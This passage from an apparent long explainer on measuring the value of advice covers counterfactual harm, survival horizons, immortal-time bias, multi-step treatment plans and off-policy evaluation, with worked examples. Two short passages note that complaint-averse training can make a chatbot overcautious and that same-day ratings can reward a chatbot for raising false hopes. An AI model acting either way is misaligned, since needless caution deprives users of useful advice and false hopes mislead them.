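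Dawid and Senn also argue that trials cannot supply the numbers that a counterfactual rule needs. Each patient in a trial either gets the drug or doesn't, so the trial shows how many survive in each group but not which survivors would have died in the other. In the example, the drug could be killing anywhere from none to 40 of every 100 patients. If deaths caused count double, the drug's score is 10 minus the number it kills, so it is worth prescribing only if it kills fewer than 10, and the trial cannot show whether it does. Other researchers narrow the range by adding records of patients who chose their own treatment, but Dawid and Senn think the assumptions this requires will almost never hold.

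Dawid and Senn's approach can account for one difference between the two drugs. A test that showed in advance who would benefit would let doctors save everyone by giving the drastic drug only to the patients who need it, but it would not save anyone extra with the gentle drug. So a wide range of possible harm is a good reason to look for such a test, even for someone who thinks doctors should prescribe the drug in the meantime.

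A patient's fate under a given treatment may not be fixed in advance. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that assuming it is can lead to a bad recommendation. A player must use a gun with either a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of killing them. If each player's result with each gun is fixed and the two results are independent, then out of every 42 players, six would die only with the first gun and five only with the second. Switching to the second gun saves six and kills five. If deaths caused count double, switching scores 6 − 10 = −4, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil instead treat each player's fate as a matter of chance, so switching lowers everyone's risk and harms nobody. By the same reasoning, a drug that raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 60% harms nobody, although some who take it will die.

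Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether "do no harm" supports the counterfactual view. Doctors have an ethical duty to take due care. When trials show that two treatments work equally well on average, a doctor can properly use either, although some patients would have done better on the other. Sarvet and Stensrud instead define a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of no treatment for patients with the same known characteristics. By that definition, neither drug in the table is harmful.

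Counting harms can also send a doctor round in circles. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Option | Results for six patients |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One dies, five still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | Three develop tuberculosis that even strong drugs can't treat, three recover with side effects |
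| Weak antibiotics | Five develop tuberculosis that only strong drugs can treat, one recovers without side effects |

In one example, the outcomes from worst to best are death, severe drug resistance, milder drug resistance, latent infection, recovery with side effects and full recovery. At least half of patients do at least as well with strong antibiotics as with none, and at least half do at least as well with weak antibiotics as with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

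### Can such preferences be consistent?

Koch and colleagues reply that counterfactual preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that rules out circular preferences. To do so, they must cover everything that would have happened under each option, not only the result that occurred. The tuberculosis circle arises because each comparison leaves out one of the options. If a doctor instead compares every option with no treatment, and a patient's result under one option gives no information about their result under another, strong antibiotics rank first, no treatment second and weak antibiotics last.

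They answer the roulette example by applying its numbers to bail decisions. Suppose five in six defendants would stay out of trouble if released, and six in seven would under cash bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks the state needs a strong justification for coercing people could reasonably choose release, although it leads to slightly more rearrests. The roulette player has no similar reason to prefer the more dangerous gun.

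This reply shows that someone can give extra weight to harm without contradicting themselves, but not that anyone should. A consistent doctor who refuses to prescribe the drastic drug still loses ten more patients in every hundred than one who prescribes it. In a May 2026 blog post about the paper, Gelman welcomed its use of the roulette example but still saw no appeal in utilities based on counterfactuals.

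### Which counterfactual scores a trial can estimate

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, address the objection that trials cannot supply the numbers needed. They prove that data of the kind a trial provides can rank decision rules under a counterfactual loss (a loss is a utility with its sign reversed) only if the loss is *additive*. A loss is additive if the part that depends on the decision is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's result.

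An evaluator can add a penalty for treating someone who would have survived untreated, because the trial's untreated group shows how common such people are. But the rule that gives double weight to deaths caused by treatment is not additive, because it depends on the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and no trial shows both.

With only two options, every additive loss ranks decision rules the same way as some ordinary loss. With three or more, an additive loss can give a ranking that no ordinary loss gives. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain each of two defendants, who are equally likely to be rearrested if released. The first would almost certainly behave under supervision, and the second probably would not. An ordinary loss compares detention with release the same way for both. A loss that includes regret for needless harshness makes detention look worse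 for the first defendant, because supervision would probably have worked.

### The triage score

In *Triage Score* (2026), Imai, Shin and colleagues apply additive utilities to a tool that advises judges. A conventional risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released. A *triage score* also considers what the defendant would do under cash bail, which gives four groups:

| Group | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested under cash bail? |
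|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A risk score cannot separate "preventable" cases, where bail prevents a crime, from "hopeless" cases, where a crime occurs with or without bail. It also cannot separate "safe" cases, where no crime occurs either way, from "backlash" cases, where bail leads to a crime that would not otherwise have occurred.

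Imai and colleagues tested the approach on a trial in Utah, in which judges saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment for a random selection of defendants. The judges were harsher than the tool. They set cash bail against its recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases without seeing the recommendation, and in 46.1% after seeing it.

Whether the judges did better with the tool depended on the values the researchers put into the score. The larger the penalty they assumed for bail, the more the results favoured judges who saw the tool's advice. Adding a little regret for needless bail usually favoured the tool as well. Adding more regret made less difference, because their formula also raised the penalty for releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble. The share of defendants who should get bail under the best simple rule also changed with these values.

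The main analysis had only two options, release and cash bail, so by Koch and Imai's result an ordinary utility could have produced every one of these rankings. The triage score adds information about what defendants do under bail, which a risk score leaves out. Regret could make a difference in a choice among several levels of bail and supervision. Imai and colleagues did not build a triage score for courts to use, but Imai (2026), in a talk also called *Triage Score*, said a randomised trial of one was being planned.

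### A cautious adviser and a bold one

Evaluators of savings advice avoid the problem of missing data because fund prices are public. Once they know what a saver would have done without the advice, whether a loss caused by the advice should count more than a missed gain depends only on values.

Suppose that a bold chatbot recommends the fund, a cautious one recommends the deposit, and a saver who counts in plain pounds follows the advice. The fund is equally likely to leave £26,000 or £16,000, the deposit leaves £20,600, and idle money stays at £20,000. The table shows each chatbot's average effect, first counting gains and losses equally and then counting losses twice:

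| What the saver would have done | Bold, equal weights | Cautious, equal weights | Bold, losses doubled | Cautious, losses doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the money idle | +£1,000 | +£600 | −£1,000 | +£600 |
| Opened the deposit | +£400 | £0 | −£1,900 | £0 |
| Bought the fund | £0 | −£400 | £0 | −£3,100 |

With equal weights, the bold chatbot is £400 better whatever the saver had planned. When losses count double, the cautious chatbot is better in the first two rows but worse in the third, where its advice causes a saver to miss the fund's good years. For a saver who would have opened the deposit, the cautious chatbot is better as soon as losses count only about 1.2 times as much as gains.

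Extra weight on harm therefore favours a chatbot that agrees with what the user already plans to do. Agreeing with every saver's plan would never cause a loss and would score £0 in every row. For savers with idle money, that is better than the bold chatbot's score of −£1,000, even though it leaves them with £1,000 less on average than the bold chatbot would.

Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. The saver with logarithmic utility prefers the deposit in all three rows because they dislike the fund's uncertainty, regardless of who chose the fund. Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor, Alice, who has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises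 the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. A risk-averse assistant reduces or cancels the investment but never makes the trade. An assistant with a strong enough aversion to harm makes the trade and leaves the investment unchanged.

Richens and colleagues regard the risk-averse assistant's behaviour as a mistake, because Alice may mind a loss caused by her assistant more than one caused by the market. But if Alice were as risk-averse as that assistant, she would want it to cancel. The harm-averse assistant is built on the assumption that the risk she started with suits her, which may not be true of someone asking for advice.

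Some savers feel worse about losing £4,000 on a chatbot's recommendation than on their own idea. That feeling is part of the outcome, so an ordinary utility function can include it without comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Including it in each saver's own utility is better than applying a fixed penalty, because some savers won't feel that way and would rather have the extra £400 on average. An evaluator can still report how many people lost money by following the advice, and how much, alongside the average. For savers who would have opened the deposit, the report on the bold chatbot would include an average gain of £400 and a 50% chance of ending up £4,600 worse off.

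### Mistakes that people notice

The organisation that provides an AI adviser has its own reasons to give harm extra weight. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give a hypothetical example in which doctors use AI to look for cancer in medical images. Detecting a cancer is worth 2, a correct all-clear 1, a false alarm −1 and a missed cancer −10.

| Per 1,000 patients, 200 with cancer | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI |
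|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 145 | 160 |
| Cancers missed | 55 | 40 |
| False alarms | 180 | 160 |
| Average value of the results | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Average value to the clinic, with blame and credit | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed, and to miss 10 they would have found. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers trace 80% of those misses to the AI, and that each traced miss costs the clinic an extra 30 in lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The clinic would also get extra credit for the 25 additional finds, but people notice only 1% of them, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. The clinic is therefore slightly better off without the AI, although the results are more than twice as good with it.

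A small change in the invented numbers could change the clinic's choice. If reviewers traced 70% of the misses to the AI instead of 80%, the clinic would do slightly better with the AI. In practice, reviewers may blame the AI too often. They already know that the patient had cancer, so they tend to overestimate how likely the doctor was to spot it unaided.

Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, the self-driving taxi service owned by General Motors. In September 2023 a report found that Cruise's taxis in San Francisco were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet as it pulled over, something a human driver would probably not have done. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and General Motors took the taxis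 off the road everywhere.

Companies that offer chatbots have a similar incentive. A saver who loses £4,000 on a recommended fund can blame the chatbot's advice, while one who misses an average gain of £400 will probably never know. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid complaints may therefore make it too cautious for its users. For example, it might send people to a doctor when they could safely stay at home. An evaluator working for users should check whether the company's score gives extra weight to mistakes that people can trace to the chatbot.

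## When advice is given, followed and judged

How much a user gains or loses by following advice also depends on when the adviser gives it, when the user acts on it, when the user reverses the decision, and when somebody measures the result. Suppose a chatbot tells a saver with £20,000 in a current account to buy the fund, which gains 30% in the first year and loses 20% in the second.

| What the saver does | Value after two years |
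|---|---|
| Buys at once and holds | £20,800 |
| Buys half at once and half a year later | £18,400 |
| Buys a year later | £16,000 |
| Buys at once and sells after a year | £26,000 |

Every row has the same recommendation and the same fund returns. An evaluator who measured the first saver's result after one year would have credited the advice with £6,000 instead of £800. If the bad year had come first, the saver who bought late would have done best and the one who sold after a year would have done worst.

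Selling after a loss can do less harm than it seems to. If the fund's odds are the same every year, a saver who holds it for two years ends with £22,050 on average. One who moves to the deposit only if the first year is bad ends with £21,890 on average, which is more than the £21,218 from two years in the deposit. If most users sell after a loss, an evaluator who assumes that they all hold will overstate the value of the advice.

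### What a fund earned and what its investors earned

Funds usually publish a *time-weighted return*, which is the growth of a single sum that an investor puts in at the start and leaves alone. A fund that gains 30% and then loses 20% is up 4%, or about 2% a year. The *money-weighted return* takes account of when a particular investor paid in. It is the constant yearly rate r that would turn the investor's payments into the final sum. For the saver who paid in £10,000 at the start and £10,000 after the gain:

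10,000 × (1 + r)² + 10,000 × (1 + r) = 18,400

The solution is a loss of about 5.4% a year, because the saver had only £10,000 in the fund during the good year but £23,000 during the bad one.

Every year, the research firm Morningstar compares funds' returns with the returns earned by the average dollar invested in them. *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) reports that nearly 23,000 US funds returned 9.9% a year over the ten years to the end of 2025, while the average dollar in them earned 8.7%. The gap was only 0.4 percentage points for funds that hold US shares, but it was much larger for a group of bitcoin funds that opened in January 2024. By June 2026 those funds had gained 8.5% a year, but the average dollar in them had lost 5.8% a year because most of the money arrived after the price had risen.

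Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, estimate that bad timing cost investors only 0.10% a year, though many people attribute the gap to it. They used the same sample as Morningstar's 2025 study, which also found a gap of 1.2 points.

The two figures differ because people tend to invest after good years, which lowers the money-weighted return even if next year's return is pure luck. Suppose two savers each put £10,000 in the fund. One adds another £10,000 only after a good first year, and the other does so only after a bad one.

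| Yearly return | Good, good | Good, bad | Bad, good | Bad, bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund, time-weighted | 30% | 2.0% | 2.0% | −20% | 3.5% |
| Saver who adds after a good year | 30% | −5.4% | 2.0% | −20% | 1.6% |
| Saver who adds after a bad year | 30% | 2.0% | 10.9% | −20% | 5.7% |

The first saver appears to have bad timing and the second good timing, but both make an average profit of £1,275, because new money earns 5% on average whenever it goes in. Hayley (2018), in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects*, calls this the *hindsight effect*. Adding money after a good year reduces that year's weight in the calculation but doesn't change what the saver can expect to earn from then on.

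Separating the hindsight effect from real mistakes is difficult. A 2018 study attributed 0.71 points of a 1.80-point gap to bad timing, but Hayley shows that its method would attribute about a third of the gap to bad timing even if returns were random. Ptak also warns against treating the gap as proof that investors are foolish, since people who invest part of every pay packet can have a gap too. Riley (2026), in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?*, adds that some individuals and funds may still suffer real timing losses.

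An evaluator can avoid the problem by calculating what the same payments, made on the same dates, would have earned elsewhere. The saver's two payments would have grown to £20,909 in the deposit, so the fund left them £2,509 worse off. If the chatbot recommended only the first payment, its advice accounts for £209 of that shortfall, and the saver's own later decision accounts for the other £2,300.

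### How the horizon can reverse a ranking

The *horizon* is how long after the advice an evaluator judges its results. A trial of cilta-cel, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, shows how much the horizon can matter. Doctors collect a patient's immune cells, a laboratory engineers them to attack the cancer, and the patient receives them in a single infusion. In *Cilta-cel in lenalidomide-refractory multiple myeloma (CARTITUDE-4)*, Einsele, San-Miguel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 419 patients to cilta-cel or standard drugs. The percentages below for the first 24 months are calculated from the trial's counts of patients, and those for 30 months are as Einsele and colleagues report them.

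| Months since assignment | Alive, cilta-cel | Alive, standard drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 94% |
| 12 | 84% | 84% |
| 18 | 82% | 74% |
| 24 | 79% | 66% |
| 30 | 76% | 64% |

In March 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked outside advisers whether the early deaths among patients assigned to cilta-cel, a cell therapy, were acceptable. *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting Introductory Comments* (Sokolic, 2024) reports that 29 patients (14%) in the cilta-cel group died in the first ten months, against 25 (12%) in the comparison group. The difference could have been due to chance, but one likely cause was the wait for the cells, since ten patients in the cilta-cel group died in those months without receiving them.

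Trials often summarise survival with a *hazard ratio*, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. Einsele and colleagues report 0.55 for cilta-cel, but that figure averages over periods with very different ratios. In the FDA's earlier analysis, the ratio was 2.40 in the first five months and 0.35 between months 10 and 15. When survival curves cross, the overall ratio depends on how long the researchers follow the patients. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* makes the same point about a trial of the cancer drug nivolumab, in which the curves crossed after about five months.

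Other treatments have an early advantage that later disappears. *Two Decades of Endovascular Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* describes a British trial of two ways to repair a dangerously swollen aorta. Within 30 days, 1.8% of patients died after the less invasive repair and 4.3% after open surgery, but by two years survival was the same. A benefit can also appear late, as it did in a trial of heart bypass surgery described in *Role of Coronary Revascularization in Patients with Ischemic Heart Disease*. The first analysis found no significant advantage over medicines alone, but after about ten years the death rate was 16% lower with surgery.

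An evaluator can calculate the average time alive up to the horizon instead of counting survivors on one date, so that the result also reflects how early the deaths came. On the figures in the table, cilta-cel patients lived roughly five days less than the others during the first year, but about six weeks longer over 30 months. Most patients would prefer cilta-cel on those figures, but a patient who mainly wants to attend a wedding in six months might not.

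An evaluator should choose the horizon before seeing any results, to avoid picking the date that makes the advice look best. The horizon should also be long enough to capture the outcomes users care about. The 14 days of the Kenyan clinic trial and the two to three weeks in the study by Luettgau and colleagues would be too short to reveal a late reversal.

Users who rate a chatbot straight after a conversation usually don't yet know how its advice will turn out, so training on those ratings can reward it for raising false hopes. A user who hears that a fund is sure to rise may be delighted that day and furious a year later if it falls. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting the rating later, in simulation. A person or a language model plays the user, makes a decision, learns how it turned out and only then rates the advice. Training then doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes, as long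 as the simulated outcomes are realistic.

### Starting the clock on the same day

People often follow advice months after they get it, and a careless evaluator can mistake their survival in the meantime for a benefit of the advice. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 patients to have an operation that has a six-month waiting list. The operation has no effect, but nobody knows this. Every six months, 10% of the surviving patients die. Half of the patients plan to have the operation.

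| Group | Patients | Deaths, first six months | Deaths, next six months | Died within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to have the operation | 500 | 50 | 45 | 19% |
| Planned not to | 500 | 50 | 45 | 19% |
| Had the operation | 450 | 0 | 45 | 10% |
| Did not have it | 550 | 100 | 45 | 26% |

In the last two rows, a useless operation seems to cut deaths by more than half. Nobody in the operation group could have died in the first six months, because anyone who died then never had the operation and was counted in the other group. Epidemiologists call that period *immortal time*.

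*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. With immortal time included, the hazard ratio was 0.56, which suggested that the treatment greatly reduced deaths. When the researchers started follow-up at the same point for every patient, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with the result of a randomised trial. The paper also cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than three-quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned start dates.

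The FDA's cilta-cel figures show the effect of leaving out early deaths. Among patients who received their treatment, 13% died with cilta-cel and 22% with standard drugs. Among all patients assigned to each group, 18.8% died with cilta-cel and 22.3% with standard drugs. Only the second comparison includes patients who died while waiting for their cells, so it is fairer for someone deciding whether to start treatment.

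In a randomised trial, everyone's clock starts on the day of assignment. Without one, people who never got the advice have no obvious start date. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* lists three ways to give them one:

- For each person who starts treatment, find a similar person who could have started that day but did not, and start both clocks then.
- Begin a new comparison every month among the people eligible at that time, then pool the results.
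- Copy every person into both groups, and drop each copy when the person does something that its group rules out.

In the operation example, the third method puts all 1,000 patients in both groups, so the 100 deaths in the first six months count in each. At six months, the evaluator drops the 450 patients who did not have the operation from the operation group, and the 450 who did from the other group. The 450 patients still being followed in each group then count twice, to stand in for those dropped, so the 45 later deaths in each group become 90. Both groups have 190 deaths per 1,000, or 19%, which is correct. With real patients, the evaluator would have to adjust the weights for age, health and anything else that affects who has the operation.

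Starting to measure outcomes too late causes a similar error. People who have used an investment chatbot for two years probably include few who lost money in the first month and gave up. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone therapy. A study of women who were already taking it suggested that it lowered the risk of heart disease, but a later randomised trial found a higher risk. When other researchers used the first study's data to compare women who were just starting the therapy with women who were not, they also found a higher risk.

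### The value of waiting

Advice to wait is also a recommendation, and its value comes from what the user learns before acting. Suppose a saver values every pound equally and will know in a month whether they are buying a house, with both outcomes equally likely. Waiting costs them £50 in missed returns.

| Advice | If buying a house | If not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the fund now | £19,500 | £21,000 | £20,250 |
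| Open the deposit now | £20,600 | £20,600 | £20,600 |
| Wait a month, then choose | £20,550 | £20,950 | £20,750 |

Waiting is the best advice, and remains so as long as it costs less than £200. Waiting has value because the deposit locks the money up for a year. If the saver could close the deposit at any time without a penalty, the best advice would be to open it now and decide next month whether to keep it.

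Doctors often have to choose between treating a patient now and waiting to see whether the patient recovers. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients will recover within a week without treatment, and the other 20 need treatment. The side effects of treatment count as a loss of 2 for each patient treated. For each patient who needs treatment, never getting it counts as a loss of 10, and getting it a week late adds a loss of 3. Treating everyone now gives a total loss of 200, as does treating nobody. Waiting a week and then treating the 20 who are still ill gives a total loss of 100.

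An evaluator who records "wait" as "no treatment" would score it at −200. One who checks the patients after a week, before anyone has had treatment, would also see only the harm from the delay. The advice should be scored at its full value only if it includes the next step, such as "come back in a week if you're no better", because otherwise the patient doesn't know when to decide and the evaluator has no complete plan to score.

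Some scoring rules encourage an adviser to wait when waiting doesn't help the user. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert and the public try to work out a number. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees one clue of each kind can average them to find the number. The expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. The score rewards each improvement on the previous forecast.

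If the expert publishes the Sunday clue, the public has a 50% chance of knowing the answer on Monday, which would leave the expert nothing to add. An expert who stays silent has a 75% chance of being able to announce the answer on Tuesday. Ban's remedy is to pay less for later improvements. He shows that this makes reporting promptly and honestly the best policy in a wide range of cases, though not in this one, where two different clues reveal the answer exactly.

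### Advice in several steps

Users often come back for more advice after seeing how the first step went. Statisticians use the term *dynamic treatment regime* for a rule that chooses each step based on what has happened so far, such as "wait a week, then treat those who are still ill."

The first step that works best on its own may not be part of the best plan. Suppose patients with depression can start with a drug or talking therapy, and those who don't recover can either switch to the other treatment or add it.

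| First step | Recover at the first step | Of the rest, recover after switching | Of the rest, recover after adding | Total if they switch | Total if they add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Therapy | 40% | 30% | 60% | 58% | 76% |

In these invented figures, the drug does better than therapy at the first step, but the best plan is to start with therapy and add the drug if needed. An evaluator who scored only the first recommendation would wrongly prefer an adviser that starts with the drug.

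Researchers can compare such plans using a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, which randomises patients again at each decision. Suppose researchers assign 200 of 400 patients to start with therapy, and 80 of those 200 recover. The researchers then randomly assign half of the remaining 120 to add the drug and half to switch to it. Of the 60 who add the drug, 36 recover.

To estimate the recovery rate for the plan "therapy, then add the drug", the researchers count each of those 36 patients twice, because only half of the patients who needed a second step had the drug added. This gives (80 + 2 × 36) / 200, or 76%. The 80 early recoveries count once. They also count towards the plan "therapy, then switch", because those patients never reached the second step. One trial can therefore estimate the recovery rates for all four plans.

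Researchers who want to compare only two plans can randomise people once, at the start. *Sequential versus upfront oxaliplatin-based therapy in metastatic colorectal cancer* reports a trial of 300 patients that compared giving treatments in sequence with giving a combination from the start. Median survival was 27.2 months with the sequence and 27.4 months with the combination. The 95% interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.33, so either plan could still be considerably better than the other.

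The same choice applies to a chatbot that people consult every month. Assigning each user at random to one version for the whole period compares complete plans of advice. Randomising again every month can show which advice works best after a good or bad month, but the effects of earlier advice carry over, so an evaluator cannot treat the months as separate experiments.

### Stale advice and changing preferences

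Good advice can become bad before the user acts on it. The risk-averse saver with logarithmic utility should choose the deposit if it pays more than about 2%. Suppose a chatbot recommends the deposit when it pays 3%, but the saver waits three months and opens one that pays 1.5%. That deposit will leave £20,300, while the fund is worth £20,396 to this saver, so following the old advice costs them £96.

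The recommendation was right when the chatbot gave it, so it deserves full marks for process quality. But "choose the deposit as long as it pays at least 2%" would have been better advice, because it would have told the saver when to reconsider. Evaluators can test whether advice still applies when users typically act on it by scoring it under the conditions at that time as well as those on the day it was given.

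Users' answers about risk are noisy, as Bakshi and colleagues found, but their plans can also change. Someone might decide to buy a house after putting the money in the fund. An adviser cannot know this in advance but can ask how likely it is. For a user who values every pound equally, the fund is better on average if the chance of a house purchase is below about 27%, and otherwise the deposit is better. An evaluator should score the recommendation using the chance that a good adviser would have estimated at the time, even if the user did go on to buy a house.

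A saver's attitude to risk can also change without persuasion from the adviser. Scoring the advice by the original attitude is then fairer to the adviser, but scoring it by the new one is more useful for deciding whether similar users should get the same advice.

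## Estimating the value of advice from past records

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure what advice adds, but it takes time, and some users get the worse adviser while it runs. Many organisations already have records of what their systems recommended and what users did next. Websites that recommend films, songs and products have used such records for decades, but have often drawn the wrong conclusions from simple counts.

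### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Designers often test a recommender system by hiding some of each user's past choices and counting how many the system puts in its top ten. Once the system is live, they count clicks, purchases or hours of viewing. A system can do well on all these measures without changing what people choose, because the easiest choices to predict are the ones people would have made without help.

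The *incremental effect* of a recommendation is the chance that the user takes the action with it, minus the chance that they take it without it. Suppose one system recommends a film to 100 people, 90 of whom would have watched it anyway, and 91 watch it. Another recommends a film to 100 people, five of whom would have watched it anyway, and 25 watch it. The first system has more viewers, but it added only one, while the second added 20.

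Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated how many clicks Amazon's recommendations cause without running an experiment. They searched nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people for days when visits to one product surged while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed flat. The extra visitors were not already looking for the recommended products, so the recommendations probably caused their clicks on those products.

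For example, suppose a book's page gets 1,000 extra visitors after a television programme, and 30 of them click on a recommended book. In this case, the recommendation causes about 3% of visitors to click. If the page normally gets 100 visitors a week and 12 of them click, the recommendation causes about three of those clicks, or a quarter.

Sharma and colleagues found more than 4,000 such surges, and their overall estimate was also that recommendations caused a quarter of the visits that came through them. About 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came through recommendations, so recommendations caused only about 8% of all visits. The products with surges were more popular than average, and the study covered only one type of recommendation. *Split-door criterion*, a follow-up that covered a more representative range of products, estimated that 50% to 80% of the traffic credited to recommendations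 would have happened without them, depending on the type of product.

Netflix's recommendations drive about 80% of viewing, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of this viewing depends on personalizing the recommendations. The researchers built a statistical model of what two million US subscribers chose to watch, and checked it against an experiment that randomly changed which kinds of title people saw. In the model, people would watch something on 16% fewer days if Netflix recommended titles at random, and on 12% fewer if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone. Random recommendations still show people something to watch, so the 16% is not the effect of removing recommendations altogether.

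Improvements to a mature system add much less. In an experiment with 8.6 million subscribers in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender system for one randomly chosen group and kept updating it for the other. Aridor and colleagues found that the updates increased viewing by 0.37% over 60 days.

Spotify has tried to stop making recommendations that don't change what users stream. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) trained a model using records from a small random group of users from whom Spotify withheld recommendations. The model predicts the chance that a user streams something after seeing it recommended and the chance that the user streams it without the recommendation. Spotify then showed a recommendation only if the first chance was high and the second was low. In a two-week test on millions of users, this cut the number of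 recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% interval from −0.86% to +0.21%.

The test shows that users hardly missed the recommendations Spotify removed. It doesn't establish Vlontzos and colleagues' inference that the other 93% were incremental. The researchers also could not calculate the incremental effect by subtracting the chance of a stream without a recommendation from the chance with one, because Spotify counted streams within minutes or hours of making a recommendation but within two days of withholding one.

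### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new rule for giving advice would perform, using only records from the old rule. Suppose a budgeting app recommends one of two savings plans, A or B, to each of 1,000 users, and a user succeeds if they still have their savings a year later. Half of the users are careful with money, and 80% of these users succeed whichever plan the app recommends. The others succeed 30% of the time if it recommends A and 40% if it recommends B. The app recommended B to 90% of the careful users and to 10% of the others.

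| | Recommended A | Of whom succeeded | Recommended B | Of whom succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 50 | 40 | 450 | 360 |
| Other users | 450 | 135 | 50 | 20 |
| All users | 500 | 175 (35%) | 500 | 380 (76%) |

B appears to be 41 points better than A, mainly because most of the users who got B were careful. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing each success by the chance that the app would make that recommendation to that kind of user. The 50 less careful users who got B then represent all 500 less careful users. The corrected total for B is 360/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 600 successes per 1,000 users, or 60%. For A it is 40/0.1 + 135/0.9 = 550, or 55%. These are the true success rates, so B is better by five points.

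These success rates include people who ignored the recommendation, so they measure the effect of offering the advice. Counting only the people who followed it would reintroduce self-selection.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few records have a large influence on it. With 1,000 users, the standard error of the five-point difference is about eight points. The evaluator would need about 10,600 records for the difference to reach twice its standard error, while a trial that recommended each plan to a random half of its users would need about 1,600 users.

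### The formulas

For each record, let x be what the evaluator knows about the user, a the recommendation and r the result. The weight w is the chance that the new rule would recommend a to this user, divided by the chance that the old rule did. The method used above is the *inverse-propensity* estimator, where n is the number of records:

estimated value = sum of (w × r) / n

The estimate can be badly off if the records happen to contain too many users with large weights. Suppose that, by luck, the app recommended B to 60 of the other users instead of 50, and 24 of them succeeded. The estimate rises from 60% to 64%. If every user with B had succeeded, it would be 110%. The *self-normalised* estimator avoids such impossible results by dividing by the total weight:

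estimated value = sum of (w × r) / sum of w

In the unlucky sample this gives 640/1,100, or 58%. It has a small bias that disappears as the number of records grows. The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a prediction of each user's result and uses the records to correct it:

estimated value = average of [predicted result under the new rule + w × (r − predicted result of a)]

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, show that this estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are accurate. Suppose the prediction is that 76% of all users succeed with B, which is too low for careful users and too high for the others. The correction takes off 16 points and leaves the true 60%. The table shows the estimates for B when the probabilities are also wrong, because the evaluator believes that the app chose between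 the plans by tossing a coin:

| Method | Right probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | 60% | 76% |
| Wrong predictions alone | 76% | 76% |
| Doubly robust, wrong predictions | 60% | 76% |
| Doubly robust, right predictions | 60% | 60% |

Dudík and colleagues' result assumes that the predictions don't depend on the records used for the correction. One way to ensure this is to build the predictions from one part of the records and correct them with the rest.

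The methods also differ in precision. In the example, the standard error of the estimate for B is 4.6 points with inverse-propensity weights, 3.9 with self-normalised weights and 3.6 with the doubly robust formula and accurate predictions. A simpler correction, which subtracts a fixed baseline from every result before weighting and adds it back afterwards, is almost as precise as the doubly robust formula. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, with enough records, the best such baseline is at least as precise as self-normalising. Here the best baseline is about 40%, the success rate of the users with the largest weights, and it gives a standard error of 3.7 points.

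### What the records have to contain

All three formulas need the probability of each recommendation. If the app did not record it, the evaluator has to estimate it from the users' details, and the estimate may be wrong.

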